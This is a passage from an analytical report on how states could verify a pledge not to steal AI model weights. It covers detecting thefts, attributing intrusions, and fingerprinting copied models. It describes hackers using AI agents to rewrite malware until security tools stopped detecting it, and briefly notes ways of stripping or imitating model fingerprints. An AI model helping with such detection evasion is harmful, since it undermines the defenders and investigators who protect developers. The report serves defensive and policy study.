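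The search worked because Google still had logs from the time of the early uploads. A company that deleted its logs after 90 days, which Mandiant describes as standard, would have found none of those uploads, because the most recent was almost eight months old. The files were also still in Ding's Google account, where the FBI found them with a search warrant. A foreign intelligence service would be very unlikely to leave its copy on Google's servers.

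In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of stealing trade secrets and of economic espionage. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that the judge threw out the espionage convictions in August because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government. The Justice Department is appealing that decision, according to the Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. The records proved in detail that Ding took the secrets, but could not prove his intent. They also don't seem to have shown that the secrets went any further, since The Wire China, in a passage on the defence's case, writes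 that prosecutors offered no evidence that he had forwarded them to anybody.

The judge thought the evidence showed that Ding's theft was "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. Yet he went undetected for more than a year at Google, which has had to deal with Chinese hackers since at least 2009. Someone with professional training would presumably be harder to catch. Model weights may be easier to detect than the files Ding took, though. A couple of thousand pages make a tiny file, but nobody could paste a terabyte of weights into a notes application, so an alarm that missed Ding's PDFs might still detect the theft of a model.

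### When investigators find nothing

Microsoft knew that someone had stolen its key but couldn't find out how. It assigned teams to test 46 hypotheses, including that an insider took the key when Microsoft created it and that a quantum computer broke the encryption. In September 2023 it announced that the hackers had most probably found the key in a crash dump, a file that a computer saves when it fails. Microsoft had no logs showing that such a file had contained the key or that anyone had stolen the file. It soon realised that its statement was inaccurate, but didn't correct it publicly until the following March. When the Cyber Safety Review Board finished its review that month, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the hackers had got the key. It suspected a break-in by the same group in 2021, again without direct evidence. If so, the hackers had the key for almost two years before anyone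 noticed.

The theft of a key is harder to detect from network traffic than the theft of a model, because a key is too small to show up in traffic figures. But the use of a stolen key is easier to detect. The hackers had to use the key on Microsoft's own systems, where a customer could spot them, while a thief can run stolen weights on his own computers without touching the developer's network again.

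Most AI developers also have less experience than Microsoft or Google. Lohn told the US congressional commission in April 2026 that they are often "relative upstarts" who have rarely been the targets of sophisticated espionage. Lohn added that their business depends on giving enormous numbers of people access to their technology. This is little evidence of how well any one company's alarms work, and outsiders can't easily check them.

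An investigation that finds no trace of theft is weak evidence that a rival has kept its promise, and how weak depends on how likely the developer was to notice a theft. Suppose country A initially thinks there is a 50% chance that country B has stolen the developer's model. If the developer would detect 90% of thefts, finding nothing lowers that chance to about 9%. If it would detect only 20%, the chance falls to about 44%, and A has learned almost nothing. Even a good result covers only one developer, and B might have stolen from another.

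A developer could estimate its own detection rate by hiring a team to steal a dummy file as large as the real weights, several times and by different routes, without warning the staff who monitor the alarms. If the staff caught only two attempts out of ten, a year without detected thefts would give A's government little assurance that none had happened. Catching nine would give it more, but a hired team may be less skilled or less patient than a foreign intelligence service, so the detection rate against a real theft could be much lower.

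The government also needs to know what the developer finds. Microsoft put off contacting the American cybersecurity agency, CISA, because it wanted to be surer of the facts. California's and New York's AI laws require incident reporting, but Lohn described it as generic and suggested that CISA might be able to order AI companies to report breaches if Congress won't pass a federal law.

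## Attributing the theft to a state

In the hypothetical theft from country A, the developer's logs lead only as far as a rented server in a third country. Before A can accuse country B, A's investigators have to work out which machines the thief used, who operated them, what organisation that person worked for, which government backed that organisation, and whether anyone in that government ordered the theft.

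Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes three levels of attribution: the machine, the human intruder, and the party ultimately responsible. In a hypothetical example, an attack on a Pentagon computer in San Francisco comes from an 84-year-old woman's computer in Arkansas, which a man in Greece has hijacked. He is a Chinese citizen and a member of a Russian crime group. The group's boss recently had dinner with a friend in Russian intelligence, who complained about the San Francisco facility but didn't mention hacking. Someone who knew all of this could still make a case for blaming Greece, China, the crime group or Russia. Identifying the machine and the intruder is a matter of fact, but identifying the responsible party also requires a rule for when a state is responsible for hacking by others.

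Rid and Buchanan (2014) observe in *Attributing Cyber Attacks* that uncertainty tends to grow as an investigation moves from technical questions to political ones. Investigators can often work out from traces on the network how an intruder got in, but they can rarely tell from those traces what his motive was or who he was working for.

### From a server to an organisation

A's investigators could start by asking the hosting company who paid for the rented server and which addresses connected to it. Those addresses may belong to another rented or hijacked machine in another country. Internet providers may also keep records of which customer used which address for only a short time. Investigators may therefore lose the trail long before they reach the thief's own computer.

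Investigators can also try to match the theft to a known hacking group. Hacking groups tend to keep the same methods, servers and kinds of target across operations, so security companies group similar intrusions under names such as APT1. If A can match the theft to a group that someone has already identified, it can reuse that identification, along with any mistake in it. Companies also draw the boundaries between groups differently, so a match to a named group may be weaker evidence than it seems.

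Investigators can link a group to an organisation through one person's carelessness. In 2014 Nathaniel Hartley, a researcher at the security company CrowdStrike, found someone using the name "cpyy" in several coordinated intrusions. Registration records linked the name to Chen Ping, whose online photo album had a folder named "office" with pictures of military hats and buildings. Hartley matched the buildings to the Shanghai headquarters of Unit 61486 of the Chinese army. Rid and Buchanan found his evidence convincing, but report that staff at two other security companies, FireEye and Kaspersky, were more sceptical of research into online identities.

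Mandiant's case against APT1, published a year earlier, was more circumstantial. Mandiant traced much of the group's traffic to networks in Shanghai and found that most of the keyboards were set to simplified Chinese. The victims were in industries that China considered strategic, and another army unit, 61398, was in the same area with a matching mission and suitable staff. Lin recounts that Mandiant had high confidence in the link but acknowledged one other possibility, that a secret, well-funded organisation of Chinese speakers had been doing the same work just outside the unit's gates for years. Because that alternative is so implausible, the circumstantial evidence is very strong.

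### What each clue is worth

The table gives a rough idea of what each kind of clue can add and how hard it would be for a thief to fake. Rid and Buchanan consider working hours and language easy to fake. The other ratings are looser judgements.

| Clue | What it can suggest | How hard it is to fake |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | A common author or supplier | Easy with code that anyone can get, hard with private source code |
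| Servers and domain names | A link to earlier operations | Easy to replace; harder to borrow from the group one wants to frame |
| Working hours | A time zone | Easy |
| Language settings and slang | Where the authors come from | Fairly easy |
| Targets | What the thief wanted | Costly, because decoy break-ins take work |
| Mistakes | A real name, address or old account | Possible to stage, but a thief can't plan the real ones |
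| Intercepts and human sources | Who gave the order | Hard, unless the other side knows about the source |

Code shared between two attacks is stronger evidence that the same group was responsible when fewer groups could have had that code. Researchers were reasonably certain that the group that wrote Stuxnet, the program that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, had also written a spying program called Duqu. The two programs shared important parts, and Duqu's developers had evidently worked from Stuxnet's source code, which Stuxnet's victims never received. But some suppliers provide the same tools to several groups, and in those cases shared code identifies only the supplier.

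Hackers' working hours are weaker evidence. When the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking in 2014, prosecutors noted that the hackers' machines checked for instructions during Shanghai business hours and stopped for lunch, nights and weekends. Other hackers could easily imitate that schedule for a few weeks, though keeping it up for years would be tedious.

The theft of a frontier model reveals little about who took it, since a great many governments and companies would like to have one. What else the thief looked for may narrow the list of suspects. If the thief also searched the developer's network for instructions on running the model on a chip that only B's companies use, that would be much stronger evidence against B than the theft of the weights alone.

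Governments with good intelligence services have a large advantage over companies because they can look beyond the victim's network. In the late 1990s, foreign hackers took large amounts of data from the Pentagon, NASA and American universities, in a case known as Moonlight Maze. The Pentagon's investigators added intercepts and human sources to the FBI's technical evidence. They also checked old overhead images of suspected buildings for newly installed communications equipment. Together, these sources let them attribute the intrusions to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

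A source inside the government may be the only good evidence of who ordered the theft. Lin thinks that if a spy in a senior leader's office reported that the leadership had ordered an intrusion, the report could be conclusive when combined with technical evidence.

Several weak clues can add up to a strong case, but only if they are independent. Lin compares them to separate radars that each faintly detect a target in the same place. They are unlikely to all be wrong unless their errors have a common cause. Language settings, slang and working hours are not independent clues if the same forger faked all three.

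### The forged North Korean fingerprint

The best-known attempt of this kind came during the opening ceremony of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang. Malware that researchers named Olympic Destroyer disrupted the organisers' network, including the stadium's Wi-Fi and the Olympic website, and some spectators couldn't print their tickets. Over the following weeks, researchers found similarities to the work of North Korean, Chinese and Russian hackers.

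The clue pointing to North Korea looked the strongest. Programs built with Microsoft's tools usually contain a small hidden block of data, the Rich header, that records which versions of the tools produced them. Kaspersky found that the header in one of Olympic Destroyer's components exactly matched that of malware from Lazarus, a North Korean group, and matched nothing else in Kaspersky's collection.

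Other features of the attack didn't fit Lazarus, so Kaspersky compared the header with the program it was supposed to describe and found that somebody had copied the header from the North Korean malware. The header identified a Microsoft compiler from 1998, but the program referred to a software library that did not exist when that compiler came out, and the rest of its code pointed to tools from 2010.

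The forgery showed that someone wanted North Korea blamed, but not who. Within weeks, American officials told the Washington Post that the culprit was the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Public evidence took longer to emerge. Andy Greenberg of WIRED later described how Michael Matonis, an analyst at FireEye, traced booby-trapped documents connected to the attack back through the servers that controlled them. He reached a domain name that hackers had also used against American state election authorities in 2016. In October 2020 the United States charged six GRU officers over Olympic Destroyer and other attacks. Russia denied involvement.

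The forger behind Olympic Destroyer copied one detail perfectly, but the rest of the program did not match it, and the forger left a link to earlier Russian operations. Framing another state convincingly would have required consistent malware, servers, targets and habits, and no incriminating communications in anyone's intercepts. The case may make false flags seem easier to expose than they are, because a successful one would still be attributed to the wrong country.

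A spy who steals model weights has less reason than a saboteur to plant false clues, because he hopes nobody will notice the theft. The greater danger to a no-theft pledge between two countries may be a third country that wants the pledge to collapse. It could steal one party's model and plant evidence implicating the other, gaining the model and causing a dispute between them. Investigators should therefore ask who would benefit from the accusation as well as who would benefit from the theft.

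### "Likely" and "high confidence"

An attribution usually reaches political leaders as a judgement with some uncertainty, and American intelligence agencies have strict rules for expressing that uncertainty. The National Intelligence University traces these rules partly to the agencies' flawed 2002 estimate on Iraqi weapons, which used terms for levels of confidence without explaining them. Congress responded in 2004 by requiring regular reviews of how well the agencies expressed uncertainty. The current rules are in *Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive better known as ICD 203, from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies.

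Analysts who give a probability must choose from a fixed set of terms. "Likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95%, and "almost certain" 95–99%. Confidence is separate from probability and concerns the basis for the judgement, including the amount and quality of the evidence, the reasoning, and how well the analyst understands the subject.

For example, if you have tossed a coin ten thousand times and got heads about half the time, you can have high confidence that the next toss has a roughly even chance of landing heads. If your only evidence is a stranger's claim that the coin is weighted towards heads, you may think heads likely, but with low confidence, because the stranger could be lying. Low confidence partly means that one new fact could change the estimate a great deal.

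ODNI forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers can confuse the two. In an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme that Lin quotes, American analysts assessed "with low confidence" that Iran "probably" had imported some weapons-usable material. They meant that this was more likely than not, but that their evidence was poor. A hurried reader could easily have taken them to mean that it was unlikely.

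In the invented case, A's analysts might write:

> The group that took the weights very likely works for country B's intelligence service. We have high confidence in this judgement because it rests on intercepted messages and on servers that the group used in four earlier thefts. The leaders of the service likely ordered the theft. We have low confidence in this second judgement because it depends on one source, who heard about the order second-hand. A plausible alternative is that the group stole the model on its own initiative and hoped to sell it.

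A minister who remembered only "country B" and "high confidence" could announce that B's leaders had ordered the theft. The alternative is included because ODNI also requires analysts to assess plausible competing explanations.

Small doubts at each step add up. Suppose the analysts are 95% sure which group took the weights, 90% sure that this group works for B's service, and 70% sure that, if it does, the service ordered this theft. The probability that all three are true is 0.95 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 60%. That still counts as "likely", but it is a weak basis for sanctions.

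ODNI's 2018 *Guide to Cyber Attribution* applies confidence levels to hacking but defines them differently from the directive. High confidence requires evidence that is beyond reasonable doubt and leaves no reasonable alternative. Low confidence means that more than half the evidence points one way but there are significant gaps. These definitions partly measure how probable the conclusion is, which the directive tries to keep separate from confidence. Under the directive, an analyst can have high confidence that B's involvement is merely likely, which would make little sense under the guide. Readers of an accusation made with "high confidence" therefore need to know which meaning the accuser intended.

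### Hackers for hire

In February 2024 somebody published hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, a Chinese company that hacked for the country's police and intelligence agencies. The files included contracts, sales material, lists of targets and employees' complaints about pay. A year later American prosecutors charged eight i-Soon employees and two Chinese police officers. According to the prosecutors, Chinese ministries sometimes asked i-Soon for particular break-ins, and at other times the company broke in on its own initiative and then tried to sell the data. The prosecutors said it had sold, or tried to sell, to at least 43 bureaus of two ministries.

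Even if A proved beyond doubt that a company like this had stolen the weights, A would still have to show how the government was involved. In *U.S. Attribution of China's Cyber-Theft Aids Xi's Centralization and Anti-Corruption Efforts*, Goldsmith (2016) expected that some Chinese groups might use the country's "very fuzzy" line between public and private to avoid detection, or work outside the government in ways that Xi did not care about.

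In 2001, the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the test in international law for attributing an act to a state. A state is responsible for the acts of its own officers even when they exceed their orders. It is responsible for a theft by a private group only if the group carried out the theft on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

Courts have disagreed about how much control is enough. In 1986 the International Court of Justice found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contra rebels in Nicaragua, but did not hold it responsible for their abuses, because that would have required "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted a looser test of "overall control" in 1999, but the International Court kept its stricter test in 2007.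 Under that test, A would have to show that B's ministry ordered or controlled this theft, and a general contract between the ministry and a hacking company would not be enough.

The 2015 promise not to "conduct or knowingly support" commercial cyber theft is broader, because money, servers or protection from the police could count as support even if the state didn't control the operation. But the people who make a state's promises may not know what other parts of it are doing. Goldsmith quotes John Carlin, then a senior American prosecutor, suggesting that some people in the Chinese government may not have known about the hacking that the United States exposed. Still, if a bureau of B's ministry paid for a theft and knew what it was paying for, B could hardly defend itself by saying that its foreign minister didn't know, because any government could then support thefts without breaking its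 promise, as long as it didn't tell its diplomats.

Under American law, a conviction for economic espionage depends on what the thief knew or intended, as Eichensehr (2020) notes and the case of Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, showed. A court could acquit a hacker who didn't know a state had hired him, even though that state had broken its pledge.

Lin adapts a scale of state involvement from the researcher Jason Healey, and points out that governments have not agreed at what point on the scale a state becomes responsible. The two tests give roughly these results for a theft that meets the pledge's other conditions.

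| What the state does | Direction-or-control test | "Conduct or knowingly support" |
|---|---|---|
| Steals the model through its own officers | Responsible | Breach |
| Orders a contractor to steal it | Responsible | Breach |
| Knowingly gives money or servers, without directing the theft | Probably not responsible for the theft itself | Breach |
| Knows of the theft and tolerates it | Not responsible for the theft itself | Probably not a breach |
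| Forbids such thefts but can't prevent them | Not responsible | Not a breach |

A state that tolerates hacking may break other obligations, including the 2015 promise to help with investigations.

A ministry that buys weights only after they are stolen doesn't clearly fit any row. It did not direct the theft, and it is hard to support something that has already happened. But if the ministry has bought from the same company a dozen times, the company steals because it expects a buyer, and the ministry knows this. A could reasonably call the purchases knowing support, but would probably need payment records, a source, or another leak like i-Soon's to prove it.

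### When AI does the hacking

Some of the clues above are losing their value. Analysts used to infer a state's involvement from the skill and labour that an attack required, as Rid and Buchanan did with Stuxnet. But Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) says that "sophistication has stopped being a reliable signal" of who is behind an operation. It describes a political activist, several criminals and a state espionage operator who each used Anthropic's Claude models to run campaigns against many victims. According to Anthropic, these campaigns would have needed many skilled people even a year earlier.

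AI also makes malware harder to match to known samples. A Russian espionage group that Anthropic calls GTG-20006 used AI agents to check whether security products recognised its tools and to rewrite any that were recognised until nothing detected them. Other hackers used stolen keys to AI services, so their activity appeared to come from the keys' owners. Investigators learn less from an attacker's working hours when AI agents carry on while their operators sleep. A language model can also write code comments in whatever language the thief wants investigators to find.

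Anthropic still linked GTG-20006 to public reporting on Midnight Blizzard, a group that the American and British governments tie to Russia's foreign intelligence service. One GTG-20006 operator spoke Russian and used the name "JackPoterz". The group's methods fitted Russian state espionage, and so did its targets, which included Ukrainian officials and makers of drone parts. Rewriting malware hides none of this evidence. In another case, a French-speaking criminal exposed the address of his own server, along with passwords and other access codes.

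This fits Rid and Buchanan's view that groups leave patterns because reusing tools and servers saves effort. That saving is shrinking, since GTG-20006 also used AI to register domain names and set up servers, and future groups may find it easy to use new ones for every operation. Groups will probably change their targets less, because their employers decide what they have to steal. A single theft by a careful group may become impossible to attribute without intercepts or human sources, but a campaign against several developers over several years would still give investigators operations to compare.

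Anthropic could also see how the hackers used its models, and A may not have such evidence. Outsiders can't fully check it, and it wouldn't exist if a thief ran an open-weight model on his own computers.

Even identifying hackers may not show whether they work for a state. Anthropic investigated a group of Chinese-speaking hackers, probably in Changsha, who targeted about fifty organisations and collected the kind of military material that would interest a state. It identified two of them as undergraduates, one of whom had interned at a Chinese security company and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another. But the group concentrated its hands-on break-ins on victims inside China, and Anthropic's account doesn't connect the students to any ministry. They could have been working for the state, hoping to sell to it, or gaining experience for a job interview.

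## Recognising a copied model from its answers

Ten months after the hypothetical theft from country A, a company in country B starts selling a model that behaves suspiciously like the stolen one. If A's investigators couldn't trace the stolen model beyond the rented server, this product may be their best remaining lead. The developer of the stolen model can sign up as a customer, send the product questions and study its replies. Asking it who made it won't help much, because the company selling it can instruct it to give any name.

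### Innocent resemblance

Two models can give similar replies without either being a copy. Their developers probably trained them on much of the same public text, and many questions have only a few sensible answers. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* that models trained independently on similar data can behave more alike than a model and its derivative do.

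The developer therefore has to test statistically whether the suspect's replies are more like the original's than an independent model's would be. It first scores how similar the original's replies are to those of many models that it knows to be unrelated. It does the same for models that it has derived from the original by fine-tuning (further training), compression or merging (combining the weights of two models). Then it sets a threshold and counts any higher score as a match. The false-positive rate is the share of unrelated models that match, and the detection rate is the share of derived models that match. A lower threshold raises both.

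A match doesn't prove that anyone stole the weights, because a distilled model may match too.

### Comparing replies to chosen prompts

The simplest tests send the suspect model some prompts and compare its replies with those of known models. A request for a love poem is a poor prompt because the same model writes a different poem each time, and so is an easy factual question, because nearly all models answer it in the same way. *AdaptPrint* (Li, Zhang and Meng, 2026) uses questions between these extremes, whose answers follow a fairly fixed line of explanation but still vary with each model's habits.

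One method compares the suspect with a pool of known models in three ways. First, every known model answers the same question as the suspect. Next, each known model reads the first part of the suspect's reply and continues it, and a program compares the continuation with what the suspect wrote. Finally, the suspect and the known models all answer a follow-up question about the suspect's first reply. The program scores the replies for similarity in meaning and wording, and the known model with the highest total is the best match. The second and third comparisons help because they start from the suspect's own words, which reduces the effect of any hidden instructions its operator has given it.

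Li and colleagues tried this on 12 models, each running under 18 sets of instructions. With three starting questions, which take only six queries to the suspect model, the method identified the right model out of 27 in 80.6% of trials. With one starting question, it was right in 56–66%. They also tried two fine-tuned versions of a Llama model under six settings each, and the method identified the right parent in 8 of 12 runs. The results are encouraging for so few queries, but two fine-tuned models are a small sample, and the figures don't cover compressed or merged copies.

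Some model in the pool will always match best, even when the suspect's real parent isn't there. Li and colleagues therefore accept the best match only if it is far enough ahead of the second best. A developer using this method would need to include other plausible parents in the pool, especially open-weight models that B's company could have built on lawfully.

### Changing the prompt slightly

Much of the detail in a model's weights never shows in its replies. *Reading Between the Lines* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces ZeroPrint, a method meant to recover more of that detail by measuring how the replies change when the prompt changes slightly.

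Their argument starts from one small unit of a neural network, with output

*Y* = *f*(*WX* + *K*),

where *X* is the input, *W* is a weight, *K* is a constant and *f* is a curved function. The output changes with the input at the rate

*D* = d*Y*/d*X* = *W f*′(*WX* + *K*).

In the first formula, *W* appears only inside *f*, which can turn quite different values into nearly the same output. In the second, *W* also multiplies the result directly. Shao and colleagues prove that, under simplifying assumptions, *D* carries more than four times as much information about *W* as *Y* does. The proof is a reason to try the method on language models, but it doesn't guarantee that the method will work, because a language model combines billions of weights and produces words.

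An outsider can't calculate the rate of change without the weights, but can estimate it from queries:

1. Ask the model to complete two short pieces of unfinished code.
2. Make four variants of each prompt by replacing a few words with similar ones.
3. Send each of the ten prompts 20 times, which makes 200 queries, to average out the randomness in the replies.
4. Use another program to turn the prompts and replies into lists of numbers that represent their meaning.
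5. Find the matrix *J* that best fits Δ*y* ≈ *J*Δ*x*, where Δ*x* is the change in the prompt and Δ*y* the change in the reply. This matrix is the model's fingerprint.

The developer does the same with its own model and measures how closely the two matrices correlate.

In Shao and colleagues' tests, a related pair of models scored higher than an unrelated pair in 72% of comparisons, against 50% for guessing. The figure fell to 61% when they sent each prompt only once. It rose to 78% when they used 14 variants instead of four, which takes 600 queries.

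### Shared mistakes

A teacher who suspects two pupils of copying looks for identical wrong answers, because matching right answers prove little. *KBF* (Knowledge-Boundary Fingerprinting; Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to models.

Nearly all models correctly answer questions about the most common facts, while a model asked about something extremely obscure may give a different answer each time. For some questions between these extremes, a model keeps giving the same answer, sometimes a wrong one, that other models give less often. Fang and colleagues prompt a model to generate obscure facts with numerical answers, question it about them under several settings, and keep the questions it answers consistently. This left between 105 and 681 questions for each of 16 commercial models.

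The test is designed for customers who suspect that a reseller is secretly serving a cheaper model than the one they paid for. It detected all 155 substitutions that would have made commercial sense, and raised no false alarms in 16 trials with the genuine model. Auditing GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive model tested, cost about $0.67 once the questions were ready.

The 155 successes don't show how often a test for stolen copies would flag a model that was developed independently. Fang and colleagues start by assuming that the two models are the same and look for evidence that they differ, so a false alarm accuses an honest reseller. A developer looking for stolen copies has to start by assuming that the models are independent, so a false alarm would accuse someone whose own model happened to share too many answers.

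In another, more relevant experiment by Fang and colleagues, four models repeated their own boundary answers 84–93% of the time, while other models gave the same answers 44–79% of the time. With 300 questions, chance would usually move these figures by only two or three percentage points. A harder problem is that a model that wasn't copied, but was trained on very similar text, might give the same answers much more often than the other models in the experiment did.

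The test also distinguished models from the same family in all 12 cases that Fang and colleagues counted. That helps catch dishonest resellers, but a test this sensitive might also treat a fine-tuned copy as a different model. They report that the test stayed stable in most of their further checks, including quantization (compressing a model by storing its weights less precisely). These checks concerned how operators run a model, so they don't show how fine-tuning or merging would affect the test.

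### Planting a secret before the theft

A developer can make innocent matches much less likely by planting something in its model before anyone steals it. The older way is to train the model to give a set reply to a secret phrase. An unrelated model almost certainly would not give that reply, and the developer can test a suspect model by sending just a handful of queries and reading the answers.

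Fine-tuning often stops these phrases from working. *EverTracer* (Xu, Han and Xing, 2025) tested two such methods, HashChain and instructional fingerprinting, on four open-weight models. Before any changes, 90–100% of the phrases worked. After fine-tuning on ordinary question-and-answer data, none of the HashChain phrases worked on any model. None of the instructional fingerprinting phrases worked on either Llama model, but 75–100% still worked on a model from Mistral. Pruning, which removes less important weights, left 30–70% of the HashChain phrases working and none of the instructional fingerprinting phrases.

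In EverTracer, the developer trains its model on 100 ordinary news texts instead of odd phrases, then later checks whether the suspect model assigns unusually high probabilities to these exact texts compared with slightly altered versions. The developer corrects the result using a second model trained on similar texts. This requires more than ordinary black-box access, because the service has to reveal the probability the model gives each token (a word or part of a word) of coming next. The procedure takes over a thousand queries if the developer sends one for every text and variant.

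Xu and colleagues recognised 97–100% of the planted texts in unmodified models, with the threshold set to flag no more than 5% of texts the developer had not planted. After fine-tuning, the figure ranged from 15% to 98%, and after pruning from 13% to 72%. The method still worked after merging, even when the marked model made up a tenth of the mixture.

Matching even 15% of the texts can be strong evidence of copying. If a model that was not copied had a 5% chance of matching each of 100 texts, and the chances were independent, it would match 15 or more only about once in 7,000 tries. A damaged fingerprint may therefore still support an accusation.

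In *KinGuard*, Xu, Tian and colleagues (2026) removed the need for token probabilities. They marked models by training them on more than 300 short stories about two invented families. To test a suspect model, they give it the first half of each story and compare its continuation with the real second half. Their score measures how well these comparisons separate the planted stories from other texts. Unmodified marked models scored 100%, and an unmarked model scored 55%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Marked models scored nearly 100% after merging and 62–100% after fine-tuning, with the lowest score uncomfortably close to the unmarked model's.

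Planting a secret can't help if the thief took the model before the developer marked it. The developer also has to keep the planted texts secret until it needs them. Some of the texts used for EverTracer made the model noticeably worse at other tasks. The models in both sets of experiments had only about 7 or 8 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently.

### Signatures in token probabilities

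Token probabilities contain some fingerprints that nobody planted. Before a model produces a token, it scores every token in its vocabulary, which may hold perhaps 100,000. It calculates these scores by multiplying a much shorter list of, say, 4,000 numbers by a fixed table of weights. Every list of scores is therefore a mixture of the same 4,000 patterns, so it lies in a 4,000-dimensional slice of a 100,000-dimensional space. Many models also rescale the shorter list to a standard length just before the last step, which confines the scores to an ellipsoid (a stretched sphere) inside that slice.

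Independently trained models have different slices and ellipsoids. Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2025) treat the shape as a signature in *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature*. A developer can work out its own model's shape from the weights, so in principle it could check a single complete list of token probabilities from the suspect model against that shape. But services that show token probabilities usually show them for only the few most likely tokens.

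The geometry also suggests that the signature would survive some changes to the model. Fine-tuning that leaves the last table of weights alone doesn't move the slice, and mild compression should move it only a little. Merging two models would mix their tables and produce a new slice, so the developer would probably need a different test.

Kuditipudi and colleagues use the order of the training data instead. A model tends to memorise texts from late in training slightly better than earlier ones. Developers usually shuffle the texts before training, so the order is random and specific to one training run. A copy keeps traces of that order in its weights, which a model trained independently on the same texts in a different order would lack.

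To run the test, the developer takes a random sample of its training texts and measures how probable the suspect finds each one. It then calculates the rank correlation, *ρ*, between those probabilities and the texts' positions in the training order. For an independent model, *ρ* should be close to zero. With *n* texts, the developer can calculate

*t* = *ρ*√((*n* − 2)/(1 − *ρ*²))

and look up the p-value, the chance that an independent model would produce a result at least this large. A correlation of 0.1 would need about 3,100 texts to reach a p-value of one in 100 million. A much fainter correlation of 0.02 would need about 79,000, a lot of queries for a customer who doesn't want to attract attention.

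Kuditipudi and colleagues applied the test to more than 40 fine-tuned versions of open models with 1 to 12 billion parameters. The p-value was around one in 100 million or lower in all but six cases. Unlike with the similarity scores, the test's false-positive rate follows from the random shuffling, so nobody has to estimate it from a collection of models known not to be copies. The test can also work without token probabilities if the developer estimates them from the suspect model's replies, but that would normally take many more queries. The fine-tuning results don't establish how well the test works on compressed or merged models.

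### The methods on one benchmark

Researchers usually test their methods on different models and measure success differently, so their headline figures aren't comparable. Shao and colleagues ran several methods on LeafBench, a collection of 149 models that developers built from seven open-weight models by fine-tuning, merging and other means. Each black-box method could send at most 200 queries to a model.

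| Method | What it compares | Detection rate at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| ZeroPrint | How replies change with the prompt | 36.6% |
| MET | The range of replies to the same prompts | 32.9% |
| SEF | The meaning of replies | 28.2% |
| LLMmap | Replies to a short fixed list of prompts | 25.3% |
| TRAP | Replies to prompts tuned on the original | 22.7% |
| REEF, with access to the weights | Activity inside the model | 63.4% |

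The best black-box method missed nearly two-thirds of the related models. Methods that inspect the weights do much better, with detection rates of up to 97.9% on a 65-model version of the benchmark in *SELF* (2025).

The ranking of the black-box methods isn't very reliable. ZeroPrint's designers ran the LeafBench comparison, and Li and colleagues got a different ranking when they tested how well each method could pick a model out of 27 under unfamiliar instructions. MET, second on LeafBench, came last in their test with 7.5%, while ZeroPrint scored 48.1%. LeafBench also includes distilled models, so a correct match may not always mean that weights were copied. Its models have at most 14 billion parameters, far fewer than a trillion.

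Still, a 36.6% detection rate is useful if the false-positive rate really is 1%. A match would then be about 37 times more likely from a derived model than from an unrelated one. A failure to match would be only weak evidence that a model was not derived, because most derived models fail to match too.

### Testing two hundred innocent models

Suppose A doesn't know which of B's companies might have the weights, so it tests 200 models, none of which is a copy. If the test has a false-positive rate of 1%, A should expect 200 × 0.01 = 2 false matches. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%.

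If one stolen copy were added to the 200 innocent models and A's test had ZeroPrint's detection rate, A could still expect two false matches but only 0.37 true ones, so about 15% of its matches would be correct. If A publicly named every company whose model matched, most of its accusations would be wrong.

A stricter threshold would reduce false matches but miss more copies. The table shows this trade-off, assuming that similarity scores follow two bell curves of equal width, one for innocent models and one for copies, spaced to match ZeroPrint's result at a 1% false-match rate.

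| False-positive rate for each model | Expected false matches in 200 | Chance of at least one | Copies detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | Over 99% | 63% |
| 1% | 2 | 87% | 37% |
| 0.1% | 0.2 | 18% | 13% |
| 0.025% | 0.05 | 5% | 7% |

To keep the chance of any false match at 5%, A has to accept missing 93% of copies.

With these curves, copies would score higher than innocent models in 92% of comparisons, but Shao and colleagues measured 72%. Some copies probably stand out clearly while others look unrelated. If so, a stricter threshold would lose fewer copies than the table suggests, and a looser one would find fewer extra copies. Li and colleagues saw the trade-off when they required a bigger lead over the runner-up. Their method rejected more unknown models but also lost correct matches.

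A would also struggle to prove that its false-positive rate was as low as 0.025%. To be 95% confident, it would have to test about 12,000 unrelated models without a false match, and there may not be that many independently trained models in the world. And 200 models on sale in B are unlikely to be independent of one another. If 30 of them derive from the same open-weight model, and that model happens to resemble A's, all 30 may falsely match.

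A could retest every match with new prompts. If the errors in the two rounds were independent, the false-positive rate would fall to 0.01% and the detection rate to about 13%. But a model that wasn't copied and still resembles the original in the first round will probably resemble it in the second.

It would be better to start with fewer suspects. If an intelligence source has already named one company, A can test that company's model alone, and an innocent model then has only a 1% chance of being flagged. But A has to choose the company before it sees the scores. If it picks the highest scorer out of 200 and treats it as the only suspect, the risk of a false match is as high as before.

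Tests with extremely low false-positive rates largely avoid the problem. If Kuditipudi and colleagues' test gives a p-value of one in 100 million, A can multiply it by 200 to account for all its tests and still get only two in a million. A well-planted secret could be similarly convincing, since a model that wasn't copied would be unlikely to give the correct family history of people the developer invented.

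### Weakened and imitated signatures

A thief can weaken a model's signature, and other people can imitate it. The survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025) covers techniques for removing fingerprints and transferring them between models. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026) showed in *Your "Pro" LLM Subscription May Actually Be "Free"* that a weaker model could pass as a stronger one in several common tests.

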